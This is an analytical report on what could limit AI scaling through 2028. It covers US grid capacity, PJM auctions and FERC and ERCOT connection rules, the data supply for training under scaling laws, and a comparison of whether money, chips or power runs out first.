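| Rated capacity needed for a 20% reserve | 197.5 |
| Accredited capacity needed, at 77% of rated capacity | 152.4 |
| Accredited capacity bought in the auction | 134.5 |
| Other accredited capacity, mostly from utilities that supply their own customers | 11.4 |
| Headroom | −6.5 |

PJM first announced a shortfall of 6,623 megawatts and later revised it to 6,517. The reserve margin for customers served through the auction was 14.4%, below the 20% target, which PJM sets so that it should run short on only one day in ten years. Missing the target makes blackouts more likely but not certain, and PJM expected that lower demand and postponed plant closures would make up much of the difference.

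Forecast peak demand had grown by 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of those. PJM would have met its target if about 7,000 megawatts of demand could have been switched off at the peak.

The next auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 megawatts short. PJM bought 3,733 megawatts more accredited capacity than in the previous auction, but only 525 megawatts of the increase came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the rest came from existing plants that had not taken part in the previous auction and from higher ratings, which also raised the amount PJM needed. A data center with a gigawatt of IT capacity needs about 1,300 megawatts at its peak, more than twice what the new plants and upgrades provided.

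Higher prices would not have fixed this quickly. The July capacity auction ended at PJM's price cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and without the cap the price would have been $555, according to Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction*. Even $555 comes to about $250 million a year for a data center with a gigawatt of IT capacity, or around 2% of its rental income, which AI companies could easily pay. But PJM held the auction only 23 months before it needed the power, and a new gas plant takes at least four years.

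Negative headroom also doesn't automatically stop a data center from connecting. In a November 2025 complaint to the federal regulator, PJM's independent market monitor argued that PJM should connect large data centers only "when they can be served reliably" (OPSI, *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer*, 2025). Without such a rule, data centers can keep connecting while the risk of a blackout grows for everyone. A forecaster who expects a shortage of power plants to limit AI should therefore also expect someone to start refusing new customers or interrupting their power.

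### Spare capacity outside peak hours

The grid has enough power plants to meet demand at its annual peak, so some of them stand idle for most of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much new demand this spare capacity could serve in each region if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's existing peak.

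Take a region with a peak of 100 gigawatts, where demand goes above 95 gigawatts in 60 hours a year and averages 97 in those hours. If data centers add a constant 5 gigawatts, they have to cut back by an average of 2 gigawatts for 60 hours:

2 × 60 = 120 gigawatt-hours

120 ÷ (5 × 8,760) ≈ 0.27% of what they could use in a year

The Duke study covered 22 regions with 95% of US demand, according to Utility Dive.

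| Share of annual use that data centers give up | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | New demand the grid could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 gigawatts |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 gigawatts |
| 1% | 88 | 126 gigawatts |

Meta already accepts 88 hours of downtime a year at many of its AI data centers, although these cuts would come on top of ordinary breakdowns. A site would earn about 100 times as much rent from an extra year of operation as it would lose each year to the largest cuts in the table. A developer should therefore accept those cuts if they bring the connection forward by even a few months.

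Small cuts in power use are especially easy, because chips lose little speed when they run slightly below full power. For deeper cuts, operators could move work to other sites, start backup generators or use batteries. Running a 1.3-gigawatt site on batteries for four hours would take 5.2 gigawatt-hours of storage, and the batteries might run out in a long cold spell.

T&D World's *New Study Highlights Opportunities to Accommodate Load Growth in U.S. Power Systems* describes the Duke result as a first-order estimate. The Duke study doesn't check whether local lines can carry the power, so it can't help a developer waiting for a transformer. It also measures spare capacity against past peaks in demand, but the grid may be at greatest risk on a cold morning when demand is slightly lower and many gas plants have failed. Goldman Sachs's estimate of spare capacity is the same as Duke's, so it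 isn't independent support.

SemiAnalysis's forecast of negative headroom is about customers who need power at every hour, so the Duke study doesn't contradict it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible data centers could unlock tens of gigawatts, but they doubt that contracts and regulations will change quickly enough. Even if they did, the extra room wouldn't last long. If data centers' yearly additions grow at a steady percentage rate from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, those from 2027 onwards would use up 76 gigawatts by early 2029 and 126 by the end of that year.

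### Whether demand forecasts are too high

Some of the demand in utilities' forecasts may never appear. A developer who needs one 500-megawatt site can request power from three utilities and build wherever it is available first. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the three forecasts together count 1,500 megawatts of demand for a single data center.

Some utilities' forecasts are changing too quickly to be reliable. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) reports that ComEd, a utility in Illinois, forecast 11 gigawatts of extra demand from large customers by 2040, up from 5 gigawatts in its forecast a year earlier. AES Ohio expects new customers to nearly triple its peak demand by 2032.

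Utilities in PJM have since lowered their forecasts for large customers. PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to cover the shortfall from the July auction. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that it may now need as little as 630 megawatts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). For that reduction, the utilities would have to remove about 6,600 megawatts from forecast peak demand. Most of PJM's shortfall may therefore have come from forecast demand that will arrive late or not at all.

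Whether lower forecasts are good news for AI companies depends on why utilities lowered them. If they removed duplicate projects, the grid has more room than it seemed to have. But they may instead have postponed real projects because transformers or lines are late, in which case the equipment shortage makes the shortage of power plants harder to see. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that connection delays make demand harder to forecast.

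Better records of what happens to each project could settle the question. The US Energy Department has asked for a way to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

Duplicate requests affect SemiAnalysis's demand forecast less, because it counts individual buildings and the chips that will go into them, and a developer may file three applications but will build only one data center. Doubts about duplicate requests do weaken PJM's auctions as evidence, because PJM bases its requirement on forecasts that start with the utilities.

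### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked it to consider standard national rules for connecting large customers. PJM (2025) warned that a uniform process would bring its own costs and delays and might slow the connection of power plants.

In June 2026 FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change its own rules. Its order to PJM proposes to define a large customer as one with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. FERC wants a clear application and study process for large customers, and agreements that protect other customers from paying for large customers' upgrades. It also wants new kinds of service for data centers willing to limit their power use when the grid is strained.

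FERC's show cause orders didn't change any rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). The major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study new data centers and power plants together in a one-year review. If a data center and a power plant are close together, the grid may need fewer upgrades than if each connected separately.

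FERC now has to rule on the proposals. Commissioner David LaCerte has said that FERC will dictate solutions if the grid operators don't fix the problems it identified (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The law firm McGuireWoods points out that FERC could also still adopt a national rule.

### PJM's own reforms

PJM's reforms have had mixed results so far. In June FERC approved expedited studies for new power plants, but PJM can consider only ten requests a year for them (PJM, 2026). The faster studies may help a few large plants start sooner, though those plants will still have to wait for turbines and transformers.

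PJM also wanted the right to interrupt power to data centers that connect without adding new power plants to match their demand. On October 9, FERC rejected most of this plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM therefore still lacks a general rule for data centers that connect before the power plants they need are built.

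PJM's special power purchase has stalled over who should pay for it. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed this after FERC approved only part of the plan. A month later, PJM (2026) filed a new version that changed how it would divide the costs. *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that bidding would open on March 1, 2027, and PJM would announce the winners on May 10.

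That is less than 13 months before the delivery year in which PJM expects a shortfall. A gas plant that started development after winning would not be ready until about 2031. To fill the gap in time, PJM would have to buy from projects that are already well advanced, or from ones that use batteries or other equipment developers can install faster.

### Interruptible power in Texas and the plains

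Grid operators elsewhere have moved faster. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central plains, already has FERC approval to offer large customers a service that doesn't guarantee power at all times.

Most of Texas has a separate grid, which FERC largely doesn't regulate. Its operator, ERCOT, used to study large customers one at a time. In a new process called Batch Zero, it studies many of them together and gives each one a maximum amount that it may draw from the grid. The rules took effect in July 2026 and created two new ways to connect:

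- A data center with its own new generators can connect with a permanent limit. For example, a 1,000-megawatt site might never draw more than 100 megawatts from the grid.
- A flexible data center without generators can connect at full size, but ERCOT can reduce its use when lines are overloaded. A 150-megawatt site might have to drop to 100 until ERCOT's utilities build more lines.

The first option lets the developer run more servers once connected, but ERCOT stresses that it doesn't shorten the wait.

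Texas's Senate Bill 6 covers data centers that want to use power from an existing plant next door. If the plant was running before September 2025, the grid operator, ERCOT, has 120 days to study how diverting the plant's power from the public to the data center would affect the grid. State regulators can then reject the deal or require the data center to use less power in emergencies. New plants don't need this review, so the law encourages developers to add capacity rather than take it from other customers.

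### Household bills and local moratoria

Data centers and households pay the same auction price for capacity, so a shortage caused by data centers raises everyone's bills. PJM's market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). The $6.3 billion is about $94 per person in PJM's territory, though businesses pay part of it and some utilities avoid the auction price by using their own plants. Data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions.

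PJM's price cap protects households, but PJM acknowledges that the cap can also reduce investment in power plants. The credit analyst William Hong notes that the cap will apply again in the auction planned for December 2026. State consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to postpone that auction until it takes data centers out of the forecast. They argue that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

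FERC wants large customers to promise minimum payments towards the grid's costs, according to the law firm White & Case. This would protect households if a data center closed early or never opened. It would also make speculative applications more expensive, which should improve forecasts. AI companies can afford such payments more easily than small developers, so the rule might help AI companies by shortening the queue.

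Local governments can block a site even if the grid has room for it. In a moratorium, a town or county stops approving data centers for a set period, often while it writes new zoning rules. As with air permits, a developer can often build somewhere else, but may then have to apply to a different utility and wait for that utility to do its own studies. Moratoria would matter much more if they spread to whole states or to the few places where large sites can still get power quickly.

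### What to watch until the end of 2027

| Observation | Starting point | Power is more likely to limit scaling | Power is less likely to limit scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in PJM's next auction | 6.8 gigawatts | Over 7 gigawatts | Under 2 gigawatts |
| New plants and upgrades in that auction | 0.5 gigawatts | Under 1 gigawatt | Over 3 gigawatts |
| Federal rules for large customers | Proposals filed in November 2026 | Most regions still without final rules at the end of 2027 | New rules in force in most regions by mid-2027 |
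| Flexible data centers connected and running | Texas rules in force since July 2026 | Under 1 gigawatt at the end of 2027 | Over 5 gigawatts |
| Delay between promised and actual connection | About 2 years in SemiAnalysis's example | Typically over 18 months | Typically under 6 months |

The auction price won't be very informative if it reaches the cap again, so the amount of new capacity matters more. A third large shortfall in a row would trigger a PJM rule that requires an emergency purchase of power. If the shortfall shrinks because utilities have cut their forecasts, the next question is whether they removed duplicates or postponed real data centers.

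Connection dates are the most direct test of how fast the grid is growing, but utilities rarely publish them. Outsiders can check companies' announced dates against satellite images and later reports of when the servers started. A data center that opens on time using temporary generators shouldn't count as an on-time grid connection.

Forecasters should count flexible connections only once they are supplying power. A project with a signed contract can still fail for lack of a transformer, and data center operators may find it harder than they expected to cut their power use on request. The first hot summer or severe cold spell after several large sites connect will be a much better test of these arrangements than any simulation.

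## How much data larger models need

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training data. A larger model can learn more from each token, but it can't learn facts that its data don't contain. Developers therefore enlarge models and datasets together, and good data could run short before chips or power do.

### The rule of thumb

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to the results of many training runs:

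loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. A bigger model shrinks the second term but not the third, so a lab that adds parameters without adding data gains less and less.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to adjust the weights. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter:

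compute = 6 × N × D = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, D comes to about 800 trillion tokens, and the model would have about 41 trillion parameters.

Because compute grows with the square of the data, a lab that quadruples its compute needs only twice as much data. But datasets recently grew 2.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Labs often use more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run for customers. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute implies about 16 trillion tokens, or 40 per parameter. At that ratio, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need nearly 1.2 quadrillion tokens.

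### How much text there is

In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains 500 trillion words, but its detailed calculation lists 500 trillion tokens, which would be about a quarter less text. The estimate is 100 trillion tokens for existing collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3,000 trillion with private text included.

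If the web grows by half by 2030, it will have 750 trillion tokens, slightly less than the rule requires. Much of that text is spam or otherwise poor. Filtering for FineWeb, a public training set, removed about 85% of the text collected. The table shows the largest training run the rule allows for different amounts of text.

| Text | Trillion tokens | Largest run with one pass, in FLOP | With four passes, if repeats were as good as new text |
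|---|---|---|---|
| Existing collections | 100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Web in 2030, after discarding 80% | 150 | 7 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |
| Web in 2024 | 500 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| Web in 2030 | 750 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Web and private text | 3,000 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ |

The choice of which text is good enough to train on matters more than the growth of the web. Copyright could also reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity, because publishers of books and news are better able to sue or demand payment than the millions of people who own blogs.

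The date when text runs short depends on how fast labs expand their training datasets. Starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a dataset that doubled every year would reach 500 trillion in 2029. If it grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach that size in early 2028.

### Sparse models and repeated text

Many recent large models are sparse, meaning they contain many groups of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. This saves compute but increases the need for data. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a scaling law to more than 280 training runs. With 10²⁰ FLOP, the best model with 32 experts would use 2.6 times as many tokens as the best ordinary, or dense, model. With 10²² FLOP it would use only 1.5 times as many, so the difference may be small at the frontier. The fits in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026)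 also imply that sparser models should train on more tokens, because they should use fewer parameters per token, which frees compute for more data.

Labs can also train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a 2023 study found almost no harm from up to about four passes, and that repetition stopped helping after about 40.

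Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly by comparing repeated text with new text in models of up to 2 billion parameters. A token was worth 87 to 102% as much on the second pass as a new one. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about 5.5 passes. Text read that many times is worth

1 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 passes of new text

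By this measure, about 250 trillion unique tokens could replace 800 trillion, but training would take 1.7 times as much compute.

Chai and Xiong also predict that a fixed dataset limits how much compute is useful. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best model had about 300 million parameters and made 5.6 passes over the data, which takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Compute beyond that made the predicted loss worse. If this limit grows with the square of the data, it would be 10²⁹ FLOP for 100 trillion tokens and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 150 trillion, close to the compute trend for 2030. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate the result to at least 100,000 times as much data.

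Sparse models tolerate repeated data less well than dense ones. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small dense models could repeat data eight times with little harm, but sparse ones got worse after four passes and fell behind dense ones at 32. Tolerance depended on the total number of parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, let sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes, though no method fully matched the results of using new data.

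Filtering text too strictly can make models worse. In one comparison by Jha and colleagues, a single pass over unfiltered web text produced better models than 32 passes over the 2.5% of it that passed a strict filter. Using a less strict filter and repeating the text a few times would probably produce better models than either.

### Images, video and synthetic text

The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI assumed that a model could represent each image or second of video with 22 tokens, which adds over 400 trillion tokens. That is nearly as many tokens as the 2024 stock of web text, but they might not improve a model's reasoning or programming much. Few researchers have measured how well learning transfers from images to text.

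Models can also write training data themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost starts with a lab that wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of its current one. The new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. If the current model reasons step by step, using ten times as much computation as usual, its text may be as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. For each token, and for each parameter of the current model, the lab needs

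10 × 2 = 20 operations to write the text

6 × 3.2 ≈ 19 operations to train on it

Synthetic text would therefore about double the compute needed for the new model. That could be worthwhile for a lab with plenty of chips. But a model can get worse if it trains mostly on its own mistakes, and as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining frontier models (pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training). The method works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it.

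### From text to checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a problem, the model makes many attempts, and a program checks the results. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. No human has to write out a solution, but the developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or software changes that must pass tests.

Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token and makes 100 attempts at each task, writing a million tokens per attempt. Writing and then training on those tokens takes about eight operations per parameter for each token:

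8 × 10¹² × 10⁶ × 100 = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per task

Using half the compute of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would then take about 125 million tasks, or over 12 billion if each attempt took only 10,000 tokens. Labs can reuse tasks, but once a model solves one almost every time, more attempts teach it little. Long, difficult tasks with reliable checks are therefore especially valuable.

It is unclear how expensive those tasks will be at scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data. They think developers may be able to expand the supply of tasks more easily than the supply of good text, and that AI systems could help build the tasks. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems, but tests of whether a legal strategy or a business plan was wise are harder to generate.

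### Learning more from the same data

Since 2025 several groups have asked how good a model can get with a fixed dataset and almost unlimited compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, the models eventually memorized the text and got worse at predicting new text.

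Much stronger weight decay and ensembling both helped. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small and discourages memorization, and the best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much data. Kim and colleagues estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 times with infinitely many, infinitely large models, but they got that estimate by fitting curves to other fitted curves.

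Running eight models for every customer would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight to write training data for one small model. That model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens. They saved a copy every two passes through the data, taught each copy partly from the previous one, and gave the most useful copies more weight in the combined prediction. After 960 passes, the combined prediction was as good as a simpler baseline's would have been with 12.9 times as much data.

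| Experiment | Training compute, in FLOP | Compared with the 20-token rule for the same data | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 times | 2.09× |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11,000 times | 3.75× |
| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 10²¹ | 350,000 times | 12.9× |

The compute figures are rough estimates based on model size and number of passes. The two groups used different baselines, so 12.9 and 3.75 aren't directly comparable, but both used a great deal of compute to save data.

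In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied how to use more compute when data is limited. With an earlier method and 100 million tokens, the loss fell until about 10¹⁹ FLOP and then rose. They used small runs to predict the best settings for large ones, and used larger ensembles of models as compute grew. The loss then kept falling up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the most they tried. The ceiling that Chai and Xiong predict therefore results partly from keeping the same training method.

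Ensembling may still not help frontier labs soon. Baron and colleagues estimate that a second model becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds

14,000 × (unique tokens)^1.9

For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, that would be true only if the lab had fewer than about 17 trillion unique tokens, and most labs probably have more. The formula comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it could be far off. But it suggests labs will first use simpler methods, such as stronger weight decay and a few extra passes over the data.

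### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

A method is data-efficient if it reaches a given loss with less new data, and compute-efficient if it does so with fewer operations. The experiments by Mandal and colleagues were extremely data-efficient but very compute-inefficient. By the 20-token rule, training on 12.9 times as much new text would have taken about 1/2,000 of the compute they used.

Data efficiency and compute efficiency affect demand for chips differently. If a lab is short of data, doubling its data efficiency is like doubling its dataset. The largest run worth paying for becomes four times as big, so the lab has more reason to buy chips and power. A more compute-efficient method, by contrast, lets a lab train the same model with fewer chips.

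A lab can also use compute-efficient methods to train a better model with the same chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* tested innovations from 2012 to 2023 and found that they saved proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If that is still true, a lab that stopped scaling would miss some of the benefit of new methods.

### Whether returns are running out

Skeptics who expect scaling to end before power or chips run out can point to the scaling law. Kim and colleagues cite a Chinchilla estimate of 0.34 for α, the exponent on parameter count. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times the parameters, which with this exponent reduces the parameter term of the loss by about a third. Reducing it by another third takes another tenfold increase in compute. If customers don't notice the improvement, labs will stop paying for the extra compute.

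They can also argue that much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Removing bad text from a dataset gives mostly a one-time gain, so progress could slow once labs have cleaned their data. Reinforcement learning might then improve only skills that a program can check.

In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI argues that compute limits general-purpose models more than data does. It expects existing text, images and video to support several more years of growth. It also expects reasoning models to use compute to generate new training data.

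Results in mathematics since then favor Epoch AI. In 2025 it gave "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of a task on which scaling had helped little. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, which makes it hard to argue that progress has stopped. But proofs are unusually easy to check, so skeptics can still argue that other skills will stall.

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but often failed at complex debugging. Both kinds of work have results that can be checked, so a good check isn't enough to guarantee that a model will succeed.

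There is less evidence about work that is harder to check. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do in AI research. Its 2025 models won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. That is real progress on a task that needs judgment, though AI research is closer to coding than most office work is. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. But companies adopt new tools slowly, so the survey is weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

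The skeptics are wrong that AI progress has stalled, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs, because labs also added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. The skeptics could still be right that larger pretraining runs are becoming a poor use of money.

### Whether data limits AI-driven research

AI systems increasingly help to improve AI, so they may find ways around the data limit. Cunningham and colleagues calculated when this process would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding people and compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The condition is

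return to research × extra research per index point × effect of better methods on the index > 1

They estimate the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, so each index point would have to increase research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That works out to a 9% increase per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high.

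A data shortage would weaken the third term, because better methods would improve a model less if it had no new data to learn from. If that effect fell by half, each index point would have to increase research effort by 31%.

Researchers disagree about whether AI-driven research will loosen the data limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and others, who argue that most new methods help models get more from the same data. If so, the limit would loosen as the research progressed. If Millidge is right, the gains depend on people finding or making better data, and faster research on algorithms won't be enough.

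AI research might also speed up without making models much better at other work. An AI system can check many of its own experiments by measuring the loss or a program's running time, but it gets much less feedback when it gives management advice or plans a long project. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think fast progress in narrow, checkable skills is more likely in the near term than fast progress in everything. But a narrow system could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would also help with work that is harder to check.

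### What to watch until the end of 2027

| Observation | Starting point | Data or weak returns limit training | They do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index gain from ten times the pretraining compute | About 15 points on the past trend | Under 5 points | Over 12 points |
| AI's record against people in research decisions | Won 64% in April 2026 | Under 70% | Over 85%, with similar gains outside AI research |
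| Labs' spending on data | No reliable total | Grows faster than compute spending while models improve more slowly | Grows more slowly than compute spending while models keep improving |
| Published gains in data efficiency | 3.75× with 200 million tokens | Under 1.5× with 100 billion tokens | Over 2× with 100 billion tokens |

The first row tests pretraining most directly, but labs now publish little about their training compute. The trend of 15 points also compares models that differ in more than size. The best evidence would come from comparing two models that a lab trained by the same method at different scales and tested before any reinforcement learning.

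The second row depends most on whether training also improves skills that a lab didn't train for. If a model trained on mathematics and code also got much better at editing or planning, labs would need fewer kinds of tasks. If each skill improved only after the lab paid for tasks in that field, data would limit how widely AI progress spread, even while compute kept growing.

Spending on data is hard to interpret unless its results are also known. A large increase could mean that good tasks are scarce, or that labs have found a kind of data they can buy. Sales at companies that supply training data, such as Surge AI and Scale AI, would give outsiders a partial figure for this spending.

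A large lab could run a test of data efficiency with 100 billion tokens. If it used compute as heavily as the single-model experiment by Kim and colleagues, the test would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-4 needed. A published failure would be informative, but readers couldn't infer failure from a lack of publications, because a lab that found a working method would have good reason to keep it secret.

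## Which limit comes first under different assumptions

The illustration below compares money, chips and power by estimating how many gigawatts of IT capacity the world could add in 2028 if each were the only limit. The one that allows the least capacity is the binding constraint. Several of the inputs are guesses, so this is not a forecast, but it shows which guesses affect the answer.

### Three limits for 2028

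AI capital expenditure is about $1 trillion in 2026, and a gigawatt of data center costs about $50 billion. Spending in 2028 would therefore pay for

$1 trillion × (1 + yearly growth)² ÷ $50 billion

AI spending would pay for 58 gigawatts in 2028 if it grows 70% a year, 34 if it grows 30% and 20 if it stays flat. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress put the capital expenditure of the top five hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If all AI spending rose that fast in 2027 and then stopped growing, it would still pay for about 33 gigawatts in 2028, so the flat case is very pessimistic.

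Chipmakers should have about 425 EUV tools at the start of 2028, and each gigawatt of AI chips needs about 3.5 of them. If Patel's figures are right, AI took roughly 30% of the tools' output in 2026. The limit in 2028 is 36 gigawatts at that share and 61 gigawatts at 50%. Both limits hold only if chipmakers have enough cleanroom space to use all their tools.

Power takes more steps, because the best figures are for the United States. The grid adds about 15 gigawatts of accredited capacity a year, which data centers have to share with factories and other new customers. Suppose AI gets two-thirds of it. After cooling and other losses, that supports about 8 gigawatts of servers. On-site plants should be running about 3 gigawatts of servers at the end of 2026. If that doubles every year, they will add 6 gigawatts in 2028. If it grows 3.7-fold a year, fast enough to put most of today's generator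 orders to use by the end of 2028, they will add 30. Patel puts the US share of AI data centers at over 70%, so dividing by 0.7 gives a world total:

Slow on-site growth: (8 + 6) ÷ 0.7 = 20 gigawatts

Fast on-site growth: (8 + 30) ÷ 0.7 = 54 gigawatts

Each cell in the next table gives the first limit and the gigawatts that the world could add.

| Yearly growth in AI spending | Slow on-site growth, AI gets 30% of EUV output | Slow on-site growth, 50% | Fast on-site growth, 30% | Fast on-site growth, 50% |
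|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Power, 20 | Power, 20 | Chips, 36 | Power, 54 |
| 30% | Power, 20 | Power, 20 | Money, 34 | Money, 34 |
| None | Money and power, 20 | Money and power, 20 | Money, 20 | Money, 20 |

The assumption about on-site generation most often changes which limit comes first. In the two rows where spending grows, switching from slow to fast on-site growth changes the first limit in three of four comparisons. Cutting spending growth from 70% to 30% changes it in two of four, and raising AI's share of EUV output changes it in one of four.

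This is partly because the range for on-site power is so wide, from 6 to 30 gigawatts. That range reflects real uncertainty, because hardly anyone has run an on-site plant of the size that developers now plan, whereas most of the EUV tools that will be working in 2028 already exist or are on order.

The slow case may also be too pessimistic. In it, the United States adds 14 gigawatts of servers in 2028, fewer than the 20 that Patel expected in 2026. That could happen if spare grid capacity runs out and utilities start turning customers away. The power limit would be higher if utilities instead accepted smaller reserves or connected data centers that agree to cut back at peak times. If a quarter of the 76 gigawatts of spare capacity in the Duke University study became available in 2028, the limit would rise from 20 gigawatts to about 40, and chips could then become the first limit even if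 on-site power grew slowly.

The power limit also depends on location, because companies can build more abroad if US power is short. If the same 14 gigawatts in the United States made up only 50% of the capacity added worldwide, the world could add about 28 gigawatts.

The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and none of these cases keeps up that pace. If chipmakers sell 25 gigawatts in 2026 and computation per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, they would have to sell 80 gigawatts in 2028 to continue that growth. If they sold 36 gigawatts that year, the computing power sold would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

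### What a gigawatt costs

The $50 billion figure is reasonable for 2026, but it may be low for 2028. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion per gigawatt for a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips, and a grid connection. According to Kress, Nvidia could earn about $25 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Subtracting the Blackwell revenue from Epoch's estimate leaves $13 billion for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. That is about a third of the total, the same share that Bernstein's analysts gave mechanical and electrical systems in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Adding $13 billion to the $40 billion for Vera Rubin gives $53 billion per gigawatt for a Rubin data center.

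Nvidia earns the $40 billion only if a customer also buys its networking and processors, so some sites will cost less. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives Foxconn's estimate of 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks and about $15 billion for everything else. Each rack would get 281 kilowatts, close to the 289 that 72 Rubin chips need if Epoch AI's multipliers for servers and networking still apply. Foxconn's gigawatt therefore probably refers to IT capacity, like the other gigawatt figures here.

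| Cost per gigawatt | Basis | Limit with 70% growth | With 30% growth | With no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $38 billion | Epoch AI, GB200 | 76 | 44 | 26 |
| $47 billion | Foxconn, Rubin | 61 | 36 | 21 |
| $50 billion | Patel | 58 | 34 | 20 |
| $53 billion | Nvidia's $40 billion plus building | 55 | 32 | 19 |
| $65 billion | Patel's figure after memory prices double | 44 | 26 | 15 |

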